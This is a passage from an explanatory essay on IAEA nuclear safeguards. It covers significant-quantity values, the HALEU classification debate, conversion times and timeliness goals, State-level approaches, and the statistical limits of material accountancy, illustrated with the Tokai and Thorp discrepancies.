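Moore's proportion fits best at plants that handle plutonium as powder or solution. Cochran and Paine described an imaginary fuel plant in which 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, where the operator can measure it only to within about 10%. The uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 kg a year. It reaches 8 kg after a little over five years, and the IAEA would then have to ask for a shutdown to clean out the equipment and weigh the plutonium. An SQ of 4 kg would require shutdowns twice as often, with the first in under three years, and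 an SQ of 1 kg would require one after eight months. The example assumes the worst case, in which all the errors run in the same direction, but it shows why plant operators had strong feelings about the size of the SQ.

The effect of all this on the IAEA's total costs is harder to estimate. In 2021 inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations and spent more than 14,600 days in the field, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*. Some of that work concerns fresh uranium fuel and natural uranium, which a new plutonium value would not affect. Kyd's guess that costs could double was also about a much larger cut, covering HEU as well as plutonium. Halving the plutonium value alone would therefore probably less than double total costs, with much of the increase at a few large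 plants. Moore is still right that the increase would be large enough to start a political argument.

### Uranium just under 20%

More recent criticism concerns the 75 kg value for low-enriched uranium. Today's common power reactors use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, but many designs for small modular reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 10 and 20%. The IAEA classes both fuels as indirect-use material.

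An analysis in the journal *Science* disputed that assumption. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) summarizes it as finding that a state or terrorist group could make nuclear weapons directly from HALEU. If so, HALEU meets the IAEA's own description of direct-use material, and the classification is wrong as well as the number of kilograms. Under the current classification, 300 kg of uranium at 19.75% enrichment counts as about 0.8 of an SQ, while the same weight at 20% counts as 2.4. Inspectors also aim to detect a diversion of the 19.75% material within a year and of the 20% material within a month.

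Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, returned to the subject in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), where he called for an urgent international review of small modular reactors that run on HALEU. He drew on a newly declassified document, nearly 50 years old, containing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's comments on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards and uranium with a high fissile content. The document shows that American officials were discussing the problem at around the time the IAEA was adopting its values. It is not enough to judge whether 75 kg is too much, because that depends on the physics and on how fast a state could enrich the material further.

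In January 2025, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, was finalising plans to commission a National Academies study of the proliferation risks, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay* (2025). She named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and the form of the fuel as important factors. The IAEA's table accounts for enrichment only by whether it is below 20%. This limitation mattered less when few civil reactors used fuel close to that threshold.

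A revision need not lower every value. It could tighten the rules for HALEU and relax them for material such as plutonium with 75% plutonium-238, which is poor weapon material but takes up accounting hours that could be spent elsewhere. The total effort might not rise by much, but the table would be more complicated, with more boundaries for governments to dispute.

### Why the values have stood since 1977

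The SQs are planning figures in a glossary and have no legal force, so the IAEA could change them without amending a treaty. Money has been the more serious obstacle. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1995 that the safeguards budget had essentially not grown in real terms since 1985, although the IAEA was inspecting more states and facilities. It said the extra resources needed were a major reason the United States was reluctant to press for lower SQs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) describes the IAEA Secretariat as still under pressure to make up for a static budget by using its resources more efficiently.

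Even if the IAEA had had more money, lowering the SQ might have been a poor use of it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq built a huge secret complex for producing weapon material, some of it near the sites that inspectors were visiting. More measurements at the declared sites would not have revealed it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding undeclared facilities was probably more important than small improvements at declared ones. It also pointed out that a lower SQ would mainly affect declared sites in the states with the largest nuclear programmes. Inspectors were already spending much of their time in Japan, Germany and Canada, which few people regarded as the states most likely to seek weapons. The IAEA also could not easily apply a smaller SQ only to states it distrusted, because its statute forbids it to discriminate between members.

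This is probably the best argument for leaving the values alone in the 1990s, but it is about priorities and does not make 8 kg a better estimate.

The nuclear industry also objected. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British company that extracted plutonium from spent fuel, told *The New York Times* that the proposal would force companies to refit their plants and transport at ruinous expense. She suspected that its real purpose was to shut down reprocessing. Her suspicion had some basis, since Cochran did say that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce, but his motives don't affect how much plutonium a bomb requires.

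A lower value would also have been awkward for the IAEA. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that conventional accounting could reliably detect the loss of even 8 kg a year at the largest reprocessing plants, because of measurement error. An SQ of 4 kg would have left the IAEA further short of its own goal and made it harder to avoid asking whether anyone could safeguard such plants adequately.

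In the *New York Times* article, weapons experts said that disinformation had probably skewed the rules, because officials wanted would-be bomb-makers to think the job was difficult. The article gives no evidence for this, and the United Nations cost estimate explains the numbers without it.

Since then, the calls for revision have been more about procedure than a particular number. Sokolski (2008), in *Falling Behind*, a report of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, wrote that the SQs, conversion times and timeliness goals were over 30 years old and needed updating. He wanted the states on the IAEA's Board of Governors to make their own reassessments, and the Board then to ask the safeguards department to recommend changes. But the governments best able to judge the amounts are those with nuclear weapons, and they could hardly publish their reasoning. The other members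 would have to accept a new number largely on trust, as they did with the old one, and this time they would also have to pay for the change.

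## Setting the time allowed for detection

Inspectors need to know how soon to come back as well as how much material to look for. A state that removes 8 kg of plutonium the day after inspectors leave has until the next inspection to turn it into weapon parts. The IAEA therefore estimates how long that work would take, which it calls the conversion time. It uses the estimate to set timeliness goals, the target times for detecting the abrupt loss of one SQ.

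### Conversion times

In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA estimates a conversion time of 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU that is already metal. Oxides and other compounds take 1 to 3 weeks, with pure compounds near the lower end of the range and mixtures and scrap near the upper end. Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel takes 1 to 3 months, because the state first has to separate it from highly radioactive waste. Low enriched uranium, natural uranium and thorium take 3 to 12 months.

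These times are short because the IAEA assumes that the state has its plants and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon ready, and has tested its processes, for example by making dummy components from a substitute material. The estimate leaves out the time to transport the material to the plant and assemble the weapon afterwards, so even this state would need somewhat longer than the conversion time.

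The assumption that the plants already exist makes a large difference for irradiated fuel. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study which concluded that a small, hastily built reprocessing plant could start extracting plutonium four to six months after construction began. The IAEA's estimate of one to three months is therefore right only if the state has already built a reprocessing plant, perhaps in secret.

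Cochran checked the estimate for metal against the American programme in 1945. He worked out from production and shipping dates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The comparison is fair because the non-nuclear parts of that bomb were also ready before the last uranium arrived. He considered 7 to 10 days reasonable for metal but three weeks too long for compounds. He also argued that the longer time for irradiated fuel should not apply to a state with a declared reprocessing plant, because the state could wait for the plant to separate the plutonium and then divert it.

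Low enriched uranium has the widest range, and the true figure depends heavily on the state's enrichment technology. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, noted that a centrifuge plant reaches full production within hours of changing what it makes, while a plant using the older gaseous diffusion process takes months.

### From conversion times to inspection dates

The IAEA set its timeliness goals in the 1970s on SAGSI's advice. It then changed them only once in 40 years, according to *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, a review by Larrimore, a retired IAEA official. The goals below are from the 2001 glossary, which Cochran reproduced.

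| Form of the material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

For irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. For unirradiated plutonium and HEU, the goal is longer than the longest estimate, and when these materials are in metal form, it is about three times the estimate.

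Suppose a store holds 10 kg of plutonium as oxide. That is more than one SQ, and the detection goal for plutonium in this form is one month, so inspectors plan twelve checks a year. If the same plutonium were in spent fuel, they would plan four. If the store held only 7 kg, they would not need to make any checks between the annual inventories, because the timetable applies only while a facility holds at least one SQ. The annual inventory is also meant to reveal slower diversion, in which the state removes small amounts that add up to one SQ over the accounting period.

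The model agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows no more than one routine inspection a year at a facility with 5 effective kilograms of material or less. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, an effective kilogram is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so one SQ of HEU is exactly 5 effective kilograms at 20% enrichment and more at any higher enrichment. One SQ of reactor fuel at 5% enrichment is 3.75 effective kilograms. The limit therefore allows monthly checks for nearly all HEU in amounts of one SQ or more, but only one visit a year for a small stock of reactor fuel, which is as often as the detection goal for that fuel requires.

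Relatively few facilities need monthly checks. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) cites the IAEA's internal evaluation for 2000, in which 58 of the 276 facilities with direct-use material had it in unirradiated form.

### Detecting a diversion and stopping it

Cochran was puzzled that the IAEA allowed a month to detect the loss of material that a state could convert in ten days. His more serious objection was that both periods are far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state, or even for the IAEA's staff to report to the Board of Governors and the Board to report to the UN Security Council.

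A state that removes 25 kg of uranium-235 as HEU metal the day after a monthly inspection could have weapon components ready by day 10. If inspectors notice the loss when they return on day 30, they meet the timeliness goal, but the components have been ready for 20 days. If a camera had revealed the removal on day 1, governments would have had nine days to confirm the report, agree on a response and make it work. A shorter inspection interval would improve detection here but would hardly ever give enough warning to prevent a weapon.

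The normal paperwork takes much longer than nine days. A state has 30 days after the end of each month to report that month's inventory changes, so the IAEA may not hear of a transfer on 1 March until 30 April. The IAEA usually sends the state its formal statement on an inspection within 60 days. Officials would move faster if a vault turned out to be empty, but they would first have to rule out innocent explanations.

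For low enriched uranium, by contrast, more frequent inspections could provide useful warning. A state that took nine months to convert the material could finish before an annual inspection, whereas inspections every three months would leave at least six months to act. The one-year goal requires fewer inspections but does not ensure that warning time.

INFCIRC/153 does not define timely detection as detection early enough to stop the state. Larrimore wants safeguards to provide "early warning", giving governments time to act before a state produces a device. The IAEA's own conversion times make this almost unattainable for separated plutonium and HEU. Cochran's objection is therefore a better argument against letting states hold these materials than for inspecting them every week.

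The one-month goal is easier to defend as a workable inspection interval. Weekly visits to 58 facilities would total about 3,000 a year, compared with about 700 for monthly visits. Roberts (2012) reports in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* that the IAEA carried out 1,750 inspections of all kinds in 2010. Seals and cameras that send their data to the IAEA can shorten the interval without more travel, but only where the state allows remote transmission.

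Late detection can also deter, particularly if the state cannot predict inspections. INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice, and otherwise requires only 24 hours' notice for plutonium and more highly enriched uranium. If inspectors have a 1 in 30 chance of arriving on any given day, a state that needs ten days has about a 29% chance of a visit before it finishes, and one that needs three weeks has about a 50% chance. The risk of being caught is somewhat smaller, since inspectors who arrive may still miss the loss. But few governments would lightly accept these odds if they expected severe consequences.

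The glossary describes the deterrent effect as essentially impossible to quantify, so the IAEA cannot show that one month deters enough. The effect also depends on how other governments would respond. Roberts found no consensus on how to treat states that violate their agreements. A government that expects little punishment, or thinks a finished weapon would protect it, has less reason to fear detection within a month.

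*The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that the IAEA's member states held a wide range of views on how much speed matters, and that many were putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted material than on deterrence through early detection. For a state that wants assurance about its neighbours, a careful inventory once a year may be more useful than several quick checks. The IAEA seems to have partly shared this preference. Heinonen reports that in its overall evaluation it gave more weight to meeting the quantity component of the inspection goal than to meeting the timeliness component.

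### From uniform criteria to State-level approaches

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards into three concepts: the facility-based concept, which dates from the design of the system; integrated safeguards, from around 2000; and the State-level concept, from 2004. The facility-based concept was most detailed in the Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors had to check at each type of facility, how thoroughly and how often.

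The IAEA introduced the Criteria in 1991. Larrimore, technical secretary of the project that wrote them, says the project began because Jon Jennekens, who became head of safeguards in 1987, wanted more consistent inspections around the world. Under the Criteria, a given quantity and type of material at a given type of facility required the same inspections in every state. This was fair in an obvious sense, but some states with large civil programmes complained of too many inspections. The workload also kept growing. According to Roberts, the material under safeguards, counted in SQs, increased fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of inspection days stayed roughly constant.

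The Criteria were also a poor defence against secret programmes. Roberts examined the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and found that the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals while the states broke the rules. The agency detected the violations only in North Korea. Larrimore defends the Criteria as suitable for states that intended to keep their commitments, but concedes they were not enough for others.

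After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA drew up the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has such a protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion in 1999. States that receive it can move to integrated safeguards, under which the IAEA reduces some checks on declared material.

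The main change to the timetable came with integrated safeguards, when the IAEA extended the detection goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year. Larrimore explains that the agency assumed it would probably detect a state's secret preparations for reprocessing. The longer goal makes sense if the IAEA is good at finding hidden reprocessing plants. But if it missed one, the state could take spent fuel just after an annual inspection and have far more than the one to three months it is estimated to need to turn the plutonium into weapon components.

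State-level approaches take this reasoning further by starting from the paths by which a particular state could obtain one SQ of weapon-usable metal. In one example from the glossary, the state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it secretly in a declared plant and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The IAEA's analysts set objectives for detecting steps along each path. An objective can have a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain period. The IAEA uses these targets to work out how often to inspect and how much to check, and sets out both in an annual plan for the state.

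Two hypothetical states with the same amount of spent fuel could need different inspections. One has a reprocessing plant and could extract the plutonium soon after taking the fuel, so inspectors need to watch both the fuel and the plant closely. The other has a single power reactor and little nuclear industry. It would first have to build or acquire a way to extract the plutonium, so the IAEA might visit its fuel less often and spend more effort checking satellite images, trade records and environmental samples for signs of a hidden plant. The original Criteria would have set a three-month detection goal for both states' fuel.

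The IAEA changed its glossary to fit this approach. The 2001 edition defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. For states without the broader conclusion, it was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a state's path to a weapon. It has no separate entry for the timeliness goals, though its entry on inspection frequency still refers to them. It also ties conversion times specifically to the Safeguards Criteria, which remain the main basis for inspections in states without a State-level approach.

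The IAEA still uses the one-month goal, although its glossary no longer lists it. The agency invoked the goal with Iran in July 2025 and by November had gone five months without access to the country's HEU, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). That gap had grown to over a year by the time of the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

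Setting a time limit for finding undeclared activities is harder than setting one for detecting a diversion, where the IAEA can start from one SQ and a conversion time. Larrimore asks what the equivalent would be for a hidden plant, how often the IAEA should look for one, and whether it has a legal basis that governments would support for setting such goals. The glossary's performance targets could cover these questions but do not answer them.

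Roberts also worries about fairness, writing in 2012 that the standards for judging whole states were still rudimentary and could make verification more political. The IAEA answers that it relies on six factual characteristics of each state and that its path analysis involves no judgement about intentions. That is a reasonable safeguard against bias, but outsiders cannot easily check how the IAEA applies it, because the State-level approaches and annual plans are internal documents. Under the Criteria, by contrast, anyone could look up the basic timeliness goal for a material in the glossary.

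### What the IAEA stopped reporting

Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argues that the agency's annual Safeguards Implementation Report to the Board of Governors became less informative during this change. The public receives the overall conclusions, but the full report has restricted distribution, as the cover of *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) shows. The loss therefore mainly affected member states, though such reports have sometimes reached the public.

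In the report for 2000, the IAEA gave separate results for quantity and timeliness at each type of facility. Inspectors fully met the timeliness component at 155 of 182 power reactors, at 3 of 4 reprocessing plants and at all 38 conversion and fuel fabrication plants. The IAEA also analysed the failures without naming the facilities or countries.

Inspectors earned a full mark only if they completed all the required checks and resolved anomalies within set times. They earned a partial mark if they completed the checks in more than 70% of the intervals and exceeded the other time limits by no more than 30%. At a plant on a monthly schedule, that meant completing at least nine of the twelve checks. A failure was not evidence of diversion, and the IAEA looked into the cause before deciding how serious the failure was.

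By the 2010 report, the IAEA had combined quantity and timeliness into a single count of facilities where it had met its objectives. For example, it met them at 151 of the 163 power reactors it evaluated in states under integrated safeguards. It no longer reported separately on direct-use material. In the 2015 report, it listed inspections and working days and included more financial information than before, but did not report whether it had met the goals.

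Roberts wrote that the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals, and Cochran wrote that inspections were less frequent than the goals required. Heinonen's figures for 2000 add up to full attainment at 309 of 352 facilities, or 88%. That contradicts Roberts, at least for that year, but Cochran could still be right about the remaining 12%. The tables Heinonen reproduces can't be used to check the same claims for 2015.

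Heinonen accepts that the move to integrated safeguards explains some of the change, since a single scoring system no longer fitted every state. But he points out that the guidelines for integrated safeguards still require minimum quantity and timeliness goals for facilities and states. The IAEA presumably still knows whether it meets these goals. Its report for 2000 gave totals without identifying any facility, so confidentiality is a weak reason for leaving the totals out.

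## Checking whether a significant quantity is missing

Inspectors check whether an SQ is missing by comparing a plant's accounts with the material physically there. The two should match exactly in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, but they almost never do in a plant that dissolves fuel or handles powder, because nearly every entry in its accounts is a measurement with some error. At the largest plants, that error can be many times the 8 kg of plutonium in one SQ.

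### Drawing up a material balance

Operators keep a separate account for each material balance area, a part of a site where they can determine how much material enters, leaves and remains. About once a year they take a physical inventory, which means measuring or estimating all the material in the area. The difference between the amount in the accounts and the amount they find is the material unaccounted for (MUF). The IAEA calculates it like this:

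MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

Receipts here include every increase, such as plutonium produced in a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as radioactive decay and measured waste.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If the operator finds only 385 kg, MUF is 15 kg, or nearly two SQs. If the operator finds 410 kg, MUF is minus 10 kg, an apparent gain.

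Neither result means that plutonium has left the plant or appeared from nowhere. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a February 2005 audit of the British nuclear site at Sellafield that reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, BNFL, insisted that nobody had removed any material. That may well have been true, but the MUF alone could not confirm or refute it.

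The operator draws up the balance, and the inspectors then check it. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, compared this to a bank audit, in which the bank prepares a financial statement and examiners test whether its entries are true, in the American Physical Society quarterly Physics and Society (1990). IAEA inspectors test the operator's entries by examining the records and measuring a random sample of the material themselves. Lovett complained that they were looking for false entries as small as 8 kg in balances that were uncertain by far more than 8 kg even when the operator had falsified nothing.

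### Items that inspectors can count

Accounting works best for items, which stay intact while they are at the site. Fuel assemblies are items, and AI chips would be too. Most reactors and fuel stores handle only items, so their material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other result points to a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that someone has to investigate.

Inspectors still have to measure a sample to confirm that the items contain what the operator has declared. The IAEA commonly plans for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of selecting at least one defective item. The chance of detecting a defect can be lower, because the instrument may miss it. In the vault example, 16 measurements gave a 50% chance of finding a dummy, but this would fall to about 43% if the instrument detected a dummy only 80% of the time. The inspector could make up for this by measuring more cans or using a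 better instrument.

### Powders, gases and solutions

Conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk, so operators have to measure it instead of counting items. To find how much plutonium is in a tank of solution, they measure the volume and analyse a sample. Some material also sticks to equipment or ends up in waste that is hard to measure. A nonzero MUF is therefore normal at these plants.

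To judge a particular MUF, inspectors need its standard deviation, σ, which describes how far measurement error typically moves the result away from the true value. If the errors in the four parts of the balance are independent, they combine as follows:

σ<sub>MUF</sub> = √(σ²<sub>opening</sub> + σ²<sub>receipts</sub> + σ²<sub>shipments</sub> + σ²<sub>closing</sub>)

The uncertainty in the total depends on whether the measurement errors are random or systematic. Suppose the plant receives its 8,000 kg in 400 batches of 20 kg and measures each batch with an error of 1%, or 0.2 kg. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. But if the instrument reads 1% too high every time, the total is wrong by 80 kg. Repeating the measurement does not reduce this error. The operator has to find it by measuring a standard whose content is known, and some of it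 usually remains.

### The smallest loss that accounting can detect

Inspectors can err by raising an alarm when nothing is missing or by failing to raise one when something is. The IAEA's advisory group, SAGSI, recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95% and a false alarm probability below 5%.

The smallest detectable loss follows from these probabilities if MUF has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. When nothing is missing, the average MUF is zero, and there is a 5% chance that measurement error alone will push it above 1.645σ. Inspectors who accept a 5% false alarm probability therefore set the alarm threshold at 1.645σ. When an amount *L* is missing, the average MUF is *L*. For a 95% chance of exceeding the threshold, *L* has to be another 1.645σ above it:

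*L* = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and draws up one balance a year with an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg. The alarm threshold is then about 132 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability is about 263 kg, or 33 SQs. To detect a loss of one SQ with the same probabilities, they would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of the plutonium handled.

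If only 80 kg were missing, the chance of an alarm would be about 26%. If 8 kg (one SQ) were missing, it would be 6%, barely above the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. The annual balance at such a plant therefore provides almost no information about whether one SQ is missing.

The table gives the uncertainties the IAEA expects at different kinds of plant, from its 2022 glossary. The last column, calculated from them with the 3.29σ rule, gives the largest amount of material a balance can cover before one SQ becomes too small to detect. The SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235 in the first two rows, which are for low enriched uranium, and 8 kg of plutonium in the others.

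| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty | Largest amount for detecting one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg of plutonium |
| Scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

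The reprocessing plant in the example handles 240 kg of plutonium every 11 days. Accounting can detect much smaller losses at smaller plants. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA reported that it could detect the loss of one SQ this way, although sometimes with difficulty, at all but one of the smaller plants under its safeguards that handled plutonium or HEU in bulk.

### Accepting more false alarms

Lyman argued in 2005 that the IAEA should tolerate more false alarms for a better chance of detecting a diversion. He pointed out that most people had accepted stricter airport screening after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At a large plant, however, accepting a few more false alarms adds little sensitivity. With a false alarm probability of 20%, the smallest detectable loss in the example would still be about 199 kg, or 25 SQs. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, inspectors would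 have to set the threshold so low that they raised an alarm in 94 out of 100 years when nothing was missing.

Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman were more cautious about false alarms in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) than Lyman had been nine years earlier. They warned that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch off the detection system.

The IAEA has instead moved toward fewer false alarms. Its current glossary gives 1% as an example of a false alarm probability, which would raise the smallest detectable loss at the same plant to about 318 kg. This strictness is understandable, since wrongly suggesting that a government has taken plutonium would be serious. But an alarm does not have to lead directly to an accusation. The IAEA explained in 1983 that inspectors follow up an anomaly to rule out innocent causes, so the final rate of false alarms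 is far below the rate in the statistical test. Inspectors could therefore use a fairly sensitive first test if they had the time to follow up the results.

### Miller's calculation and the dispute over 1%

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the 3.29σ rule to the reprocessing plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, which was designed to take in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. According to Lyman, Miller assumed an uncertainty of 1% and one physical inventory a year, and found that the smallest detectable loss would be 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 SQs. His result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, which is why it is slightly below the 263 kg in the example.

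The IAEA did not dispute the arithmetic. For a plant of this size, it had itself set an "accountancy verification goal" of 250 kg, a relaxed target based on what it thought measurements could achieve. But Lovett thought the 1% figure was out of date. He cited estimates of 0.2% to 0.4% for what a modern plant could attain and took 0.3% as a reasonable middle value, which lowers the detectable loss to about 75 kg, still more than nine SQs.

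The IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing has stayed at 1%, but this is weak evidence about what current instruments can do. Lyman, revisiting Miller's analysis in 2005, took the unchanged figure as perhaps the best sign that measurement had made little progress, and it is the same in the 2022 glossary. However, the IAEA set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and has not updated them as it updates its targets for individual measurements. According to Lovett, it also decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten the accountancy goal to match better measurements, because that would penalise operators for measuring well.

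A better way to settle the question would be to compare the MUFs of large plants over many years with their estimated errors. The IAEA derives these estimates, called performance values, from paired measurements by operators and inspectors. Each applies to a particular facility, material and method, so they would be far more informative than one figure for all reprocessing plants.

The accountancy verification goal seems to have disappeared. Lyman could not find it in the IAEA's 1991 inspection criteria or its 2001 glossary. He noted that some people saw its removal as a move to a stricter standard, but he suspected that it also hid an embarrassing number. The 250 kg figure was useful to outsiders because it showed roughly how much plutonium could go missing before the annual accounts would reveal it.

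### The plutonium in the Tokai fuel plant

The best-known accounting discrepancy under IAEA safeguards occurred at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan, which mixed plutonium and uranium oxides to make reactor fuel. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operators noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking to the equipment inside glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves. Safeguards specialists call such material "holdup".

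The operator, a government-funded corporation known as PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States on a system to measure the holdup without opening the boxes. Lyman puts the system's overall uncertainty at about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, and 15% of that is about 10 kg, more than one SQ. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, the measurements were too uncertain to rule out the loss of an SQ.

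The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, take out the powder and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC resisted, and the dispute went on until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that the group wanted the US State Department to seek the plant's closure, and described the material as enough for nine atomic bombs. On 10 May, Japanese officials confirmed that plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A PNC spokesman said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

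PNC then agreed to shut the plant down, recover the plutonium and replace the old glove boxes, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. This supports its explanation for most of the plutonium, but the remaining discrepancy could still have been larger than one SQ. The announcement also came more than two years after the discrepancy became public, while the IAEA's timeliness goal for such material was one month.

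The MUF at Tokai had grown by an average of about 12 kg a year, close to the 15 kg that Cochran and Paine assumed for their imaginary fuel plant. The new equipment reduced the problem but probably did not end it. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, lists a MUF of 11.8 kg in the national accounts for 2004. Most of it came from plutonium that had stuck in glove boxes during fuel fabrication, which the operator could enter in the accounts once it had instruments to measure it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States later suggested the Tokai plant's safeguards as a model for new fuel fabrication lines, so specialists seem to have considered the improvements successful.

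Scrap caused another problem at Tokai. Press reports in the mid-1990s estimated that it contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, much of it too impure to measure well. The instruments had an error of 10 to 50%, far above the 4% the IAEA expects for scrap. With 150 kg of plutonium and an error of 10%, the standard deviation is 15 kg, so the smallest detectable loss is about 49 kg, or six SQs. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which the operator would make the scrap more uniform so that a laboratory could analyse it.

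In January 2003, Japan disclosed a separate discrepancy of 206 kg at the Tokai reprocessing plant, between the plutonium the plant was supposed to have received in spent fuel since 1977 and the amount it had measured. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. His doubt seems justified for the waste and cladding. The decay figure is easier to calculate, although it depends on the original mix of isotopes, which was uncertain.

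### Drawing up balances more often

At large plants, the IAEA mainly deals with these limits by drawing up balances more often, so that less material passes through the plant in each period. The plant in the example handles about 160 kg of plutonium a week. With an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation for that flow is 1.6 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is 5.3 kg, which is less than one SQ.

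But this calculation leaves out the material inside the plant at the start and end of the week. If the plant holds 500 kg at both times, and the operator measures it with an independent error of 1% (5 kg) each time, the standard deviation of the weekly balance is √(1.6² + 5² + 5²) = 7.2 kg, and the smallest detectable loss rises to about 24 kg. More frequent balances therefore help most when the plant holds little material or the operator can measure it very precisely.

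A full physical inventory every week is impractical, because preparing the plant, cleaning out the equipment and measuring everything takes about a week. In 1983 the IAEA thought four shutdowns a year were the practical maximum and most operators would accept only one or two. It was therefore studying near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator estimates the inventory from readings in the tanks while the plant is running. Lovett thought this was feasible because most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in storage tanks between process steps, where the operator can measure volume and concentration.

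Frequent balances can also reveal a slow loss. If someone removed 8 kg over a year, the average would be only 0.16 kg a week, far too little to notice in any one balance. Statisticians therefore add up the weekly MUFs and test whether the total has started to rise or fall at a different rate. An instrument that always reads slightly high makes the total drift steadily, and they can allow for this only if the error stays about the same from week to week.

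Lovett cited a study by Gupta and Bicking, which estimated that even with the traditional 1% uncertainty, near-real-time accountancy could provide credible assurance against the loss of 18 kg in a week or 24 kg over a year. He thought measurements with 0.3% uncertainty should bring this down to the goal of 8 kg, though he admitted that simply scaling the result was not strictly correct. He concluded that safeguards at reprocessing plants could be effective but were not yet so in 1990, and he blamed politics more than technology.

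An accident at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, later cast doubt on this optimism. In 2001 BNFL and officials of Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. In 2005 BNFL discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for about nine months. The leaked liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 SQs. The accounting staff had not noticed any anomaly until eight months into the leak.

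The accounting staff noticed the problem before anyone in charge of safety did, and BNFL said afterwards that the accounting system was not designed to follow material so closely. Thorp is therefore poor evidence of what a well-run near-real-time system could achieve, and better support for testing such a system before inspectors rely on it. In 2014 Kuperman and colleagues still considered it an open question whether instruments had improved enough to deliver the full benefits of near-real-time accounting.

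### Seals, cameras and process monitoring

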